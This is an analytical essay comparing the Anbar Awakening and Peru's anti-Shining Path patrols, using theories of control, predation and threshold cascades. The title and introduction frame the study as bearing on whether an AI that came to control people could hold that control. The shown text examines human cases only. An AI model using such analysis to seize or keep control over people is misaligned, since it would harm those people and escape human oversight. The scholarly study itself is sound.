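# When people turn on the armed group that rules them: the Anbar Awakening, Peru's rondas campesinas, and whether control by an AI would be as fragile

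## The question and the two cases

In 2006, Sunni Arab tribes in Anbar, a province in western Iraq, took up arms against al-Qaeda in Iraq (AQI), the jihadist group that then dominated much of the province and later became the Islamic State. More than twenty years earlier, peasants in the Peruvian Andes began fighting Shining Path, a Maoist party that hoped to build its revolution on their support. Both AQI and Shining Path lost territory they had ruled, and many of the people who drove them out had earlier obeyed them, fed them or fought for them.

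The usual explanation has four steps. An armed group takes over a place by force. It then preys on the residents, taking their goods, businesses and lives. An outsider with money and weapons makes the residents an offer, and they change sides. US President George W. Bush gave a short version in September 2007 while defending his strategy in Iraq. He said the people of Anbar had suffered under "Taliban-like rule", were sick of it, and asked the Americans for help (Bush 2007, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). In a radio address published a few days earlier, he had recalled a columnist who wrote, a year before, that the United States had lost the war in Anbar (White House 2007).

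David Kilcullen, an Australian counterinsurgency specialist advising US forces, gave a fuller account after spending part of that summer with the tribes. His *Anatomy of a Tribal Revolt* (Small Wars Journal, 2007) describes quarrels over marriage, murdered sheikhs and seized businesses, and a revolt that spread along lines of kinship. Retellings tend to omit that he also thought the tribal leaders were acting mainly out of self-interest and saw an outside chance that they would switch back.

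Either case is enough to show that populations under armed rule sometimes break free, so control by force is fragile in at least a modest sense. The four steps suggest a more ambitious claim, that abusive rule tends to provoke a revolt that succeeds. Force invites abuse, abuse makes enemies of the people whose food and silence the rulers need, and sooner or later somebody offers those people a way out. But two famous successes cannot establish this claim, because they leave out every population that suffered as much and remained under its rulers. Whether control by force is fragile in this stronger sense also matters for an AI that came to control people.

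### Control, collaboration and ways of leaving

Control is an armed group's ability to be present in a place, exclude its rivals and punish disobedience. It comes in degrees. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas distinguishes places where government troops and officials can move safely day and night, places where insurgents keep them out day and night, and a contested zone in between, where a garrison may hold a village by day and insurgents may raid it after dark.

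On that scale, AQI's hold on Anbar was incomplete. By the summer of 2006 its snipers and assassins had stopped the government from functioning in Ramadi, the provincial capital, according to the Institute for the Study of War's summary *Anbar Awakening*. But a US brigade was operating in the same city. Shining Path came closer to full control in the Tulumayo valley of central Peru. The police left the valley in 1987 after an attack on their post, according to *Comités de Autodefensa (CAD)*, a chapter of the final report of Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. For the next two years Shining Path appointed village officials and taught the villagers ambush tactics and the use of explosives.

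Collaboration means help that residents give an armed group, such as information, food, labour, taxes or fighters. It includes both willing and forced help, because an observer can seldom tell them apart. Kalyvas cites a description of rice farmers in the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, who might act outraged at a Communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The village Vietcong would then report that 90 percent of the villagers backed the revolution, while the government's village chief would report that more than 95 percent had voted. Obedience to AQI or Shining Path is therefore poor evidence of what people wanted, and a sudden revolt does not necessarily mean that their views had just changed.

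Predation means that a ruling group takes more goods, trade, people or lives than residents accept as part of its rule. If the revolt itself counts as proof that residents no longer accepted what the group took, then predation causes revolt by definition and no case could show otherwise. The evidence for predation therefore has to come from complaints, killings and seizures recorded before the revolt, or in places that never had one.

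People can break with a ruler by degrees. The mildest way is to withdraw help, by dodging taxes, shirking work or fleeing. Informing, or secretly passing names and movements to the ruler's enemy, is more dangerous. The most dangerous way is to fight openly, as a village does when it forms a militia. In Kalyvas's scheme, individuals or whole villages can withdraw help, openly or secretly. Informing is private and done by individuals, while going over to the other side is public and done by individuals or whole communities.

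The three need different numbers of people. Kalyvas notes that the Vietcong were satisfied with one or two secret collaborators in a government-held hamlet, because the damage an informer does hardly depends on how many other informers there are. Open fighting needs many people at once and exposes all of them to reprisal, meaning violence by the ruling group against those who turn on it, or against their families and neighbours.

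Side-switching here means going from obeying or helping one armed side to openly helping its enemy. When whole communities or factions do this, it is mass side-switching, which is what made Anbar and the Andes famous. Shirking and leaks don't count as side-switching, and a ruler can survive them for years, so even many signs of discontent under an armed group are not evidence that its control is about to break.

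### Iraq: AQI and the tribes of Anbar

Sunni Arabs make up about a fifth of Iraq's population, and under Saddam Hussein they held most of the senior posts in the ruling Baath Party, the army and the administration. The US-led invasion of 2003 ended that. *Elite Bargains and Political Deals Project* (Shapland 2018), a case study written for the British government by a former Foreign Office analyst, traces the Sunni insurgency largely to two decrees of May 2003, in which the occupation authority purged Baath officials and disbanded the army. The decrees left many trained and armed men without work or standing, and former soldiers filled many of the insurgent groups that followed. These groups wanted to drive out the Americans and take the state back from the Shia majority.

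AQI emerged in 2004 under Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who swore allegiance to Osama bin Laden that year. It shared the other insurgents' aims and added two of its own, a global jihad and a war on the Shia, whom it considered heretics. Kilcullen estimated that 95 percent of its foot soldiers were Iraqi, but described its leadership as overwhelmingly foreign, with Egyptians at the top. Many of the Iraqis came from cities, and he wrote that some tribal leaders considered townsmen foreigners too.

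An Iraqi tribe is a network of kin under sheikhs, and Kilcullen stresses that tribes are part of the wider society. More than 85 percent of Iraqis claim some tribal affiliation, including many city dwellers, and the sheikhs form a hierarchy alongside the official one. Most people in Ramadi belong to the Dulaimi. Shapland reports that some Anbar tribesmen lived partly from smuggling across the Syrian border and from robbery on the road between Amman and Baghdad. Tribes also took part in the insurgency. CTC Sentinel (2008), a journal of the US military academy at West Point, gives the example of the Zobai, a tribe with close ties to two insurgent groups, whose leaders had fought the coalition since 2003.

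The people who switched sides in Anbar were largely insurgents leaving one alliance for another. Al-Qaeda in Iraq (AQI) was the strongest armed group in much of the province by 2006. That September Abdul Sattar al-Rishawi, a sheikh in Ramadi, proclaimed the movement that became known as the Anbar Awakening. He claimed 30,000 men from 25 tribes, according to Justin Lynch's *What Do We Really Know About the Anbar Awakening?* (2017). Shapland warns that leaders of anti-AQI groups sometimes based such numbers on weak evidence.

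The United States backed the movement with troops and then with wages. In 2007 Bush sent an extra 4,000 marines to Anbar as part of the surge of about 30,000 troops. By December the Americans were paying more than 60,000 armed Sunnis in local guard units across Iraq, known as the Sons of Iraq. Historians disagree about when the revolt started. A review in The American Interest (2010) dates it to early 2006, among the Albu Mahal tribe at al-Qaim on the Syrian border, while Shapland dates the resistance there to the spring of 2005.

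### Peru: Shining Path and the peasant communities

Shining Path, formally the Communist Party of Peru, began its war in 1980 in the highland department of Ayacucho. In its documents, it described the peasantry as the basis of a people's war that would spread from the countryside to the cities. The first organisers in some districts were university students with political training, and they found sympathisers. Peruvian governments had long neglected the highlands, and the party punished people whom villagers disliked. Kalyvas cites a list of its most important targets: abusive merchants, cattle thieves, corrupt judges and drunk husbands.

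The peasants of the region, mostly Quechua speakers, lived in communities with their own authorities and a tradition of settling disputes by agreement. They also had old quarrels between villages and within families. Villagers in the Tulumayo valley sold potatoes in regional markets, while settlers in the Apurímac valley, on the edge of the jungle, grew coffee, cacao and, increasingly, coca.

Within two years Shining Path had driven the state's representatives out of the Ayacucho countryside. The first communities turned on it between late 1982 and early 1983, in isolated outbreaks that mostly brought reprisals. Larger numbers followed in 1984 and again from 1988. Their main backers were the Peruvian marines and army, who organised villages into patrols, gave some of them weapons and forced many unwilling villages to take part. In the Apurímac valley, drug traffickers also paid dues to the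 patrols. By the early 1990s Shining Path had lost its main highland zones. Several patrols included men who had served Shining Path, and a woman from Vinchos told the truth commission that such men had murdered first for the party and then against it.

Researchers call these patrols rondas campesinas, or rondas, but the same name is used for a different movement in northern Peru. Peasants in Cajamarca and Piura organised unarmed rondas, chiefly against cattle rustling. In November 1986, Alan García's government recognised them in Law 24571 as peaceful, democratic and autonomous. The rondas that fought Shining Path formed in the central highlands. They carried weapons, at first spears, clubs and slings, and in practice they were subordinate to the armed forces. In November 1991, Alberto Fujimori's government gave them legal standing as self-defence committees in Legislative Decree 741. The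 northern patrols were not a revolt against an insurgent ruler, so their success against rustlers is no evidence about Shining Path. In this report, "rondas" without a qualifier means the armed highland patrols.

### Five explanations

The common account combines two causes, abuse and outside money. At least three others compete with them, and each would leave somewhat different traces.

The abuse explanation is that people revolted because their rulers had become unbearable. AQI assassinated sheikhs, and Shining Path killed village authorities and better-off peasants. Predation could also be economic, and Shapland thinks AQI's attempt to take over the smuggling trade drove the resistance at al-Qaim. If abuse was the cause, revolts should follow it closely in time and place, and milder rulers should have kept their people's support.

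The cynical explanation is that people switched sides for pay, and it has some support inside the US Army. Colonel Gian Gentile, whom Shapland quotes, credited part of the fall in violence to a decision by senior officers in 2006 to pay former enemies large sums to become allies. Wages for the Iraqi guards had reached more than $400 million by January 2009. In Peru the nearest equivalent is the traffickers' money, which bought guns and paid full-time fighters. The order of events matters most in testing this explanation, because pay can explain the switch only if the money, or at least a credible promise of it, came first.

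Another possible explanation is that people had long wanted to break away but could not survive the attempt until a force from outside the community could protect them from reprisal. Shapland writes that most of the Iraqi groups that tried before the autumn of 2006 fell apart under AQI's attacks, whereas the later ones had US combat power beside them. If protection was the deciding factor, equally abused communities should sustain a revolt where such a force is nearby and be massacred or stay silent where it is not.

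A fourth explanation is rivalry among local leaders. Many senior sheikhs had left Iraq, and Kilcullen saw that younger men who remained could use an alliance with the government to win patronage and secure their positions before the older men returned. Shapland says only that Rishawi claimed to lead his tribe. In Ayacucho, feuds between families and villages became part of the war, and young patrol commanders displaced an older generation of authorities. On this view, the choice of side depended on who stood to gain locally, and the ruler's conduct may have been little more than a pretext.

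The last candidate is fear of a worse enemy. Shapland reports that some Sunni leaders had concluded that they had lost the civil war to Iran and its Iraqi Shia clients, and they began to see the Americans as protection. In Peru, people often feared the state itself. The marines added to the violence when they entered the Apurímac valley in 1983, and a peasant leader there, Hugo Huillca, said that nobody could be neutral any more because all the neutrals were dead. A villager there might join the patrols for safety from the soldiers who backed those patrols.

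Several of these can be true at once. Kalyvas notes that students of rebellion have drawn up lists of five, eight and even twenty-seven motives for taking part, and he finds the reasons for joining pro-government militias just as mixed. In a later article, *Ethnic Defection in Civil War* (2008), he argues that the best predictors of whether people take up arms against their own ethnic group's insurgents are which side controls the territory and how much violence the insurgents have already used. Why a man joins a patrol is also a separate question from why his whole valley rose in one year and not three years earlier.

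How widely the lesson about fragility applies depends on which of the five explanations is right. If abuse alone is enough to turn people against a ruler, any cruel ruler is in danger. If people also need a protector, a ruler with no strong rival nearby can be as cruel as it likes. If people switched sides because they feared someone else, a ruler could lose their support without treating them any worse.

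## What theory says about when people turn on their rulers

Each of the five explanations starts with a revolt and works back to a cause. Kalyvas starts with the more common situation, in which people, including many who dislike the armed group ruling them, obey it for years. He argues that control produces collaboration, so whichever side controls a village will get food, information and recruits from it, largely regardless of what the villagers thought of that side before the war.

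### Why people help whoever is in control

His reason is that most people put survival first. A long war ruins crops and trade, so the armed groups have less to hand out each year, and promises about land or justice persuade fewer people. Violence still takes few resources, so civilians come to help the side they fear more, even if they would rather see the other one win. But people fear a threat only if they believe it. They believe threats against informers only where the group can find informers and the enemy can't protect them, and both depend on control.

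Causation also runs the other way, because a group with good information can keep its enemy out more easily. To separate the two directions, Kalyvas describes a village where people prefer the insurgents, but an army drives the insurgents out by purely military means. The villagers start helping the army although their opinions have not changed. If the army stays long enough, their opinions may change too.

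The most useful comparison in his chapters is between Mozambique and Tanzania. Both governments created new villages for peasants, and peasants in both countries disliked them about equally. In Mozambique, thousands joined the RENAMO insurgents, partly for the chance to destroy those villages, but only after RENAMO had established military control nearby. In Tanzania, no insurgent group challenged the state, and the peasants' resentment did not lead to an insurgency. Similarly, the authorities in Vietnam forcibly moved peasants into camps on government territory. Many became Vietcong sympathisers as a result, but the camps never became a security problem and most refugees cooperated with the government.

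Control can change hands quickly, and collaboration can shift with it. After Shining Path took over Peru's Ene valley in 1988 and posted forces at its entrance and exit, the population "joined" the party. When the army began to retake the valley in 1991, the same peasants enlisted in militias against Shining Path. A Taliban fighter who changed sides in 2001 said he had joined the Taliban because they were stronger and was leaving because the Northern Alliance was now stronger.

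Direct fear is only one of the seven channels Kalyvas lists. A group in control also shields residents from its rival's reprisals. It may be the only army a young man has ever been able to join, and its staying power persuades people that it will win. It can lower rents or hand out land, and it can register the inhabitants and watch for strangers. Finally, its enemy tends to treat the whole area as hostile and attack it, which ties residents more closely to the group.

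Kalyvas calls the record anecdotal. He chose cases from dozens of wars to make his argument plausible, so they show that control can override people's preferences but not how often it fails to. He also concedes that fear alone cannot sustain a ruler in the long run. Researchers still build on his argument. *Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa, 2025) combines it with James Fearon's work on bargaining and war.

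Abuse still matters when militias look for recruits. In Chechnya, a rebel leader killed a man in front of his family, and within three months the man's son had raised a small force and killed the leader in an ambush. A Communist commander in the Philippines blamed the spread of vigilante groups partly on his own side's "too much taxing" and mistreatment of villagers, which the military had exploited. Perhaps abuse leads people to join a militia, but whether one can exist at all depends on control.

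### Why a secure ruler takes less

Kalyvas writes more about why people obey than about why one armed group robs them more than another does. The economist Mancur Olson took up the second question in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He was puzzled by Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his subjects heavily and used his army to suppress bandits. Most of his subjects apparently much preferred him to the bandits, although he robbed them too, and did so every year.

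Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next bandit will take it. A stationary bandit, who holds a territory and lets nobody else steal there, wants his victims to plant again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a valley grows 100 sacks of potatoes when nobody taxes it, and one sack fewer for every percentage point of tax. A tax of 90 percent leaves a harvest of 10 sacks and brings the ruler 9. A tax of 50 percent leaves a harvest of 50 and brings him 25, the most he can get, so self-interest alone keeps him from taxing more. He also has reason to prevent the murder of his subjects, because he would lose their taxes. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

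This restraint depends on whether the ruler expects to stay. Olson argues that a ruler who expects a short tenure profits by seizing any asset worth more than the taxes he could collect on it before he goes. For example, a herd might be worth 100 and yield 10 a year in tax. Ignoring interest and herd growth, a ruler who expects to last twenty years can collect 200, so he will leave the cattle alone. If he expects to last only four years, he can collect 40, so he will take the herd.

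Olson's argument about autocrats also applies to an insurgent group that is losing control. Once an army moves into the next valley, the group expects to rule for less time, so it seizes more, which gives residents another reason to turn on it. This suggests that in Anbar and the Andes the loss of control may have come first and produced both the predation and the opportunity to revolt, whereas the common account is that predation caused the loss of control.

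Some of Kalyvas's examples fit this explanation. The Vietcong recruited mainly by persuasion between 1957 and 1962 and later introduced a draft, and Shining Path's punishments grew crueller over the years. But a poorer countryside would also have made both groups more coercive, whether or not they expected to lose.

Olson's bandit also cares mainly about revenue. *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that much of the argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, and cites Stalin and Mao as real stationary bandits. Olson does allow for motives other than wealth, since he attributes most of the social cost of autocrats to their desire for military power, prestige and larger domains. The objection still has force for AQI and Shining Path, which wanted a religious war and a revolution. A secure ruler with aims like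 these might be as brutal as a frightened one, or more so, because nobody can stop him.

### A household's decision

A simple rule can combine survival with what the ruler takes. Let T be what the group takes from a household, d the risk that the group kills a member although the household obeys, and L the loss if that happens. Staying then costs T + dL. If the household turns, it faces a risk of reprisal q and may receive pay w, so turning costs qL − w. The household turns when

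qL − w < T + dL, or equivalently q < d + (T + w)/L.

The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities in Anbar or the Andes. Let L = 100, T = 10, d = 0.05 and w = 5. The household's expected loss from staying is 15, and it turns if the risk of reprisal is below 0.20, or below 0.15 without pay.

If the group still has assassins in every neighbourhood, so that q = 0.50, the expected loss from turning is 50 before pay. The household would need pay of 35 to break even, seven times the wage in the example. If an outside protector brought the risk below 0.15, the household would turn without pay.

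In the arithmetic, each unit of pay compensates for one percentage point of risk, but few governments can pay a whole province seven times the going wage, so in practice pay cannot replace protection. The same pay also offsets less risk as the loss, L, grows. If L were 1,000 because reprisals killed whole families, a wage of 5 would compensate for only half a percentage point of risk. Kalyvas cites a similar view, that most benefits an armed side can deliver will not offset a high risk of violent reprisal.

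In this example a wage of 5 changes the decision only when the risk is between 0.15 and 0.20. Below that range the household turns without the wage, and above it the wage is too small. If protection first brings the risk down to around 0.18, a modest wage can look decisive. An observer who sees recruits signing up on payday may then conclude that money caused the revolt, even though the same wage would have achieved nothing a year earlier, before the protection arrived.

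Under this rule, theft alone has a weak effect, and killing obedient people has a much stronger one. At q = 0.50 and with no pay, theft alone would make the household turn only if the group took more than 45, over four times as much as before. Without any extra theft, the household would turn if d rose from 0.05 to 0.45. The difference between the danger of turning and the danger of obeying deters people, and a group that kills at random removes that difference. This is why Kalyvas insists that effective violence has to discriminate between those who disobey and those who don't.

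The rule leaves a lot out. Revenge and pride can make people turn even when the risk is too high under the formula, and people can often flee. They also have to guess q, usually with poor information. The most serious omission is that q depends on what the neighbours do.

### Why a village may rise together or not at all

A group that can easily kill one defiant family will have more trouble killing sixty. Suppose the risk of reprisal is 0.50 for a household that turns alone and falls by 0.005 for every other household that has already turned. The household with a wage of 5, which accepts a risk just below 0.20, will wait until 61 others have turned. Without the wage, it will wait for 71. If a garrison cuts the risk of turning alone to 0.30, the household with the wage will turn after 21 others have.

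A village of 100 identical households would therefore not revolt, because no household is willing to go first. Yet if they all revolted at once, each would face a risk of half a percent and be much better off than under the group. A revolt may therefore not start even if everyone in the village wants one and knows it would succeed.

Real households differ in how readily they will fight. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter's main example is a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to 100 households deciding whether to fight an armed group. Suppose one household has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The household with threshold 0 fights alone, the household with threshold 1 then joins it, those two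 bring in the household with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are fighting.

If the household with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the boldest household would still rise, but nobody would be willing to be second. The revolt would end with one participant, whom the group could easily kill. In Granovetter's notation, r(t) is the share of households that have joined by step t, F(x) is the share with a threshold of x or lower, and r(t+1) = F[r(t)]. The process stops where F(r) = r, which in this village happens at 1 percent.

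The two villages are the same by any ordinary description. Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming the first riot on a crowd of radicals and the second on one demented troublemaker among solid citizens. He warns that one cannot safely infer what people wanted from what the group did. A valley that rose against Shining Path need not have hated it more than the quiet valley next door did.

If every household in the second village lowers its threshold by one, all 100 join again. A slightly higher tax, a small wage or a visible patrol could each have that effect, and people would attribute the revolt to whichever came last.

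The ruling group can also prevent a revolt by killing the people most willing to start one. If it kills the five boldest households in the original village, the lowest threshold left is 5 and nobody starts, even though the other 95 are no more loyal than before. They would revolt only if each lowered its threshold by at least five, or perhaps if five outside soldiers arrived and the households counted them as having joined. By this logic, AQI had good reason to assassinate sheikhs and, later, to go after leaders of the Awakening. But murders also enrage the survivors, and if five killings lower everyone else's threshold by five, the group has gained nothing.

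Macy and Evtushenko (2020) returned to Granovetter's model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group, so the exact numbers should not be given too much weight. If a household with a threshold of 2 sometimes acts after seeing only one other act, the rest will then follow. Chance is less likely to close a larger gap, such as one of five households.

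Villagers also usually join a revolt in groups, since an assembly or a respected sheikh can commit sixty households at once. Olson argues that small groups can often cooperate without coercion, because each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit and can make its help conditional on the others'. A revolt is much easier to start where the armed group has left local assemblies and leaders in place. Kinship also helps. Kalyvas cites a study of the Irish Republican Army from 1916 to 1923 in which brothers made up 37 to 58 percent of the battalions examined.

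Zorri (2016), in *Understanding the Sunni Awakening with Complexity Theory*, applies a related idea to Anbar, arguing that individuals decided one by one to side with the Americans and that the movement gained momentum only after enough of them had done so. This is plausible, but any movement that grew large must at some point have had enough members to grow, so its growth alone does not establish a cascade. That would require knowing the order in which people joined and whether the later joiners had waited for the earlier ones.

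### Hidden opinions and surprise

Neither the villagers nor their rulers can see anyone's threshold. Timur Kuran, an economist at Duke University, used this fact to explain the East European revolutions. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he distinguishes people's private preferences from the ones they show in public. East Europeans hid their dislike of their governments, which misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. The governments looked invincible, but opposition could grow very quickly once enough people lost their fear.

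This explains why 1989 surprised the leaders and participants as much as it surprised foreign observers, which a theory based on grievance alone does not. In February 2011 Kuran extended the argument, in a Project Syndicate essay called *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, to the Arab uprisings and to any country where repression keeps people from expressing political preferences openly. The same condition clearly holds in villages under an armed group.

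Hidden hatred is hard to test as an explanation, because it can account for a revolt and also for the lack of one, if people are assumed to be still afraid. What people say afterwards is of limited help, since someone who fed AQI for two years has a strong reason to say, once it has gone, that he always hated it. Private evidence from before the revolt would be better.

Such evidence sometimes shows the opposite. The Vichy authorities in France opened private letters, and Kalyvas cites a count of 4,352 letters from the Montpellier region in December 1943 that mentioned acts the regime classed as terrorism. Of these, 3,976 were hostile to the resistance and 142 were sympathetic. Some writers may have suspected that a censor would read their letters, but the result is still a reason not to assume that silent people secretly side with the rebels.

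### Killings between insurgent factions

Many of the men who turned on AQI were insurgents with their own weapons and commanders, so their position was unlike that of a frightened household. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2012), the political scientist Paul Staniland argues that lethal competition between insurgent factions is an important cause of defection to the state, a process he calls fratricidal flipping.

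When several groups are fighting the same government and one tries to dominate the others by killing their members, a weaker faction may switch to the government's side, even if its opinion of the government hasn't changed. Its rivals come from the same community and often know its people and hiding places, and it may be too weak to fight them and the government at once. The government is then the only force strong enough to protect it, and the government gains fighters who can identify insurgents by sight.

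In the decision rule, these killings raise d, the risk of staying. If d for a faction's members rises to 0.40 and the other numbers stay the same, they will turn at any reprisal risk below 0.55. A faction can also coordinate more easily than a village, because a commander can bring his men over together.

Staniland developed his theory from the Sunni defections in Iraq and then examined it in Kashmir and Sri Lanka, where some factions defected and others did not. He found that killings between insurgents were the main trigger. Government policy was secondary, and deep ideological disagreements mattered surprisingly little. Because the theory was based on Iraq, the Awakening is not an independent test of it. The theory should also explain Ayacucho less well, because the people who turned on Shining Path there were mostly peasants with no rival guerrilla army of their own.

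### What each explanation predicts

Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro faced a similar problem in *Testing the Surge* (2012), which asks why violence in Iraq fell in 2007. They worked out what one should observe if each explanation were true and compared this with events district by district. The same approach gives the following list for revolts against an armed group. It separates Olson's point about threatened rulers from the simpler claim that abuse provokes revolt. It also includes local rivalry and fear of a worse enemy, the two explanations from Anbar and Peru for which this section presents no formal theory.

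| Explanation | What one should observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Control decides collaboration | People turn after the group has lost the ability to keep its enemy out, and they help whichever side holds the place | Lasting revolts where the group was secure and no rival force was near |
| Abuse provokes revolt | Complaints, seizures and killings rise shortly before the revolt, and milder rulers keep their support | Quiet places that suffered just as much |
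| Threatened rulers take more | Seizures rise after the group comes under attack | Heavy seizures where the group felt safe |
| Pay | Money, or a credible promise of it, comes before the switch, and units dissolve when wages stop | Units that fought for months before anyone paid them |
| Outside protection | Equally abused communities succeed near a garrison and fail far from one | Unprotected communities that survived sustained reprisals |
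| Thresholds | A slow start and then a rush, with similar neighbours ending up on different sides | Communities that joined at a steady rate, whatever their neighbours did |
| Hidden opinions | Surprise on all sides, and private dislike on record from before the revolt | Private records of real support until shortly before the switch |
| Killings between factions | Factions switch soon after a rival kills their members, and factions left alone stay loyal | Factions that switched without having suffered an attack |
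| Local rivalry | The first to switch are ambitious men with little standing, whose competitors back the other side | Established leaders who switched first and gained nothing |
| Fear of a worse enemy | Switches follow gains by the third party, even where the ruling group behaves no worse | Switches where no third party was a threat |

Several of these explanations will be hard to tell apart. In Anbar the Americans brought both soldiers and wages, so separating the effects of protection and pay requires comparing when each arrived, or finding places that received one without the other. Control and protection are even harder to separate, because a garrison that protects people who switch sides also takes control of the area. But the two explanations predict different behavior from people whom the old ruler treated well. If control determines which side people take, they will go over to the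 garrison as readily as anyone else. If protection only frees people to do what they already wanted, they will hold back, and only those the ruler abused will rise.

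## Anbar from 2004 to 2007, including four failed revolts

Sheikh Abdul Sattar al-Rishawi proclaimed a revolt in Ramadi in September 2006. It was at least the fifth by Anbar's tribes, according to Kilcullen in The American Interest. The earlier attempts help separate the rival explanations, because each time Sunni tribes in the same province turned on the same jihadists, with the same foreign army nearby.

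### From alliance to domination

Anbar's insurgents accepted al-Qaeda's help because they wanted the Americans out. *Al-Anbar Awakening Volume II* (Montgomery and McWilliams, 2009) collects interviews with Iraqis from the province, and Major General John Kelly, who commanded the Marines there in 2008, describes similar conversations in the foreword. Anbaris complained to him about the disbanding of the army, midnight raids on innocent men, and a day in April 2003 when American troops allegedly shot more than 70 unarmed people in Fallujah. They saw the alliance as a marriage of convenience, since al-Qaeda had money, organisation and men who were willing to die.

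At al-Qaim, on the Syrian border, AQI's men promised the tribes weapons and money and told them they had a religious duty to fight the occupiers, according to *Al Sahawa—The Awakening Volume III-A* (Knarr, Alford and colleagues, 2015). The volume is part of a study for the US Defense Department that draws on interviews with Iraqis and Americans.

The war then made the tribes more dependent on their ally, AQI. Smith and MacFarland, two US Army officers, wrote in Military Review in 2008 that the Americans had killed or captured many tribesmen, which left the sheikhs less able to provide for their people. AQI recruited from the families that needed money.

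Fear of the Shia had a similar effect. Most of the Iraqi soldiers first stationed in Anbar were Shia from the south, and residents took them for agents of the Shia militias. After AQI bombed a Shia shrine in Samarra in February 2006, Shia death squads began killing Sunnis, and Kilcullen writes that many Sunnis came to see AQI as their only defence. AQI had done much to create this danger, but Sunnis who thought of turning on it had to consider who would protect them from the militias afterwards.

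Fallujah, between Ramadi and Baghdad, was the first Anbar city that Zarqawi's men helped rule. Insurgents held it from April to November 2004, after an American assault had stalled. Knarr, Alford and colleagues (2015), in *Al Sahawa—The Awakening*, describe how the insurgents imposed an extreme version of Islamic law and severe punishments, and how their suspicion that anybody might be a spy made matters worse. Farhan De Hal Farhan, a resident who fled with his family that September, concluded that the extremists were enemies of the Iraqi people. He told his story in al-Qaim, where he later became mayor.

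The Americans retook Fallujah in November, and many of the surviving insurgents moved up the Euphrates to Ramadi, Hit, Hadithah and al-Qaim. Only about a tenth of Anbar's people lived in al-Qaim district, but foreign fighters, money and black-market goods entered Iraq there. AQI took over the smuggling routes, skimmed the profits and killed people who resisted. By March 2006 it had murdered, neutralised or absorbed most of the rival insurgent groups in Ramadi, and it proclaimed the city the capital of its caliphate.

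### Four attempts, 2004 to early 2006

The Albu Nimr, a large and cohesive tribe based around Hit, tried to change sides early in 2004. According to Biddle and colleagues, they offered men as local police and civil defence troops in return for American money, weapons and support. The Americans assigned a dozen Special Forces soldiers to the tribe. Most other US troops in Anbar were busy with Fallujah, and relations became tense when the Nimr declined to help there. In mid-2004 the jihadists began serious attacks on the tribe and killed many of its men. Others left, and the alliance collapsed.

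Marines left the Hit and Hadithah area twice in 2004 to fight in Fallujah, and insurgents moved in and hunted down residents who had worked with the Marines. Knarr and colleagues write that the residents decided intermittent security was worse than none. Residents refused to commit themselves until they saw evidence that troops would stay.

The Albu Mahal at al-Qaim made the next attempt. AQI had told local tribal leaders that it alone would be in charge of security. On 2 May 2005 seven men shot and beheaded Major Ahmed Adiya Asaf, the district's newly appointed police chief, in the market area of the border town of Husaybah. That spring the Albu Mahal and some of the Albu Nimr formed an armed group called the Hamza Brigade. Biddle and colleagues give no figure for its size.

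By May the brigade was asking for American help, but it received little. US forces launched an operation near al-Qaim without coordinating with the brigade, whose leaders complained that nobody was protecting them from AQI. By September AQI had driven the brigade out, and it had dissolved. The men who kept fighting withdrew to the town of Aqashat, where they no longer had much influence.

That autumn US Special Forces organised a militia called the Desert Protectors, with many recruits from what was left of the Hamza Brigade. They trained and equipped between 45 and 60 Sunnis, who fought alongside them in Operation Steel Curtain, the offensive that cleared al-Qaim in November 2005. The programme then directed local men into the Iraqi army and police, perhaps 1,000 of them at its peak.

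It broke down when the coalition insisted that these recruits be ready to serve in other parts of Iraq. They had joined to defend their own homes, and about a third resigned. According to Musings on Iraq (2014), a blog on Iraqi affairs, the dispute eventually led both tribes to stop working with the Americans. An earlier post on the same blog, Musings on Iraq (2009), instead attributes the group's destruction to an indiscriminate US operation against insurgents. Biddle and colleagues mention no such operation.

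The al-Qaim revolt probably should not count as a failure. Between August and October 2005, the coalition and Iraqi force in western Anbar grew from 3,200 to about 14,000 troops. By March 2006, a Marine battalion had set up about 16 positions in the district, where marines and Iraqi soldiers lived among the residents and each company worked with a particular tribe. An Iraqi brigade commander said that AQI had fled to Rawah, 57 miles to the east.

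In *The 2005 Iraqi Sunni Awakening* (2015), Knarr argues that the Awakening began at al-Qaim a year before Sattar's proclamation. Cosmonaut's *Anbar Awakes* (2026), a magazine history of the insurgency, credits the Albu Mahal's revolt and coalition operations with evicting AQI from western Anbar in 2005, and describes AQI's attempts to return the following year. Biddle and colleagues concede in a footnote that US forces worked with the Albu Mahal again to hold the area after Steel Curtain. Knarr's team had an interest in the matter, since his co-author Colonel Dale Alford commanded the Marine battalion that set up the positions there. But the three accounts are compatible. The Hamza Brigade and the Desert Protectors both fell apart, but the district stayed out of AQI's hands because a large garrison remained there.

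The attempt in Ramadi had the broadest support. Muhammad Mahmud Latif, a respected insurgent commander there, had begun arguing for a political settlement after the defeat at Fallujah, according to Cosmonaut's *Black Banners on the Two Rivers* (2024). In late 2005 he and Sheikh Nasser al-Fahadawi led 17 elders, most of them from the Fahad tribe, in setting up the Anbar People's Council. Many of its members came from the 1920s Brigade, a prominent Sunni guerrilla faction, and resented AQI's crimes and its seizure of smuggling income. On 28 November the council decided to break with AQI and send tribesmen into the police.

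On 5 January 2006 a suicide bomber attacked a crowd of police recruits at a glass factory outside the city. *Al Sahawa—The Awakening Volume IV* (Knarr, Alford and colleagues, 2016) reports 56 recruits dead and 60 wounded, while Biddle and colleagues put the dead at 70. By late January AQI had also killed almost half of the council's founding elders, including Sheikh Nasser, and by the end of the month the council had disbanded.

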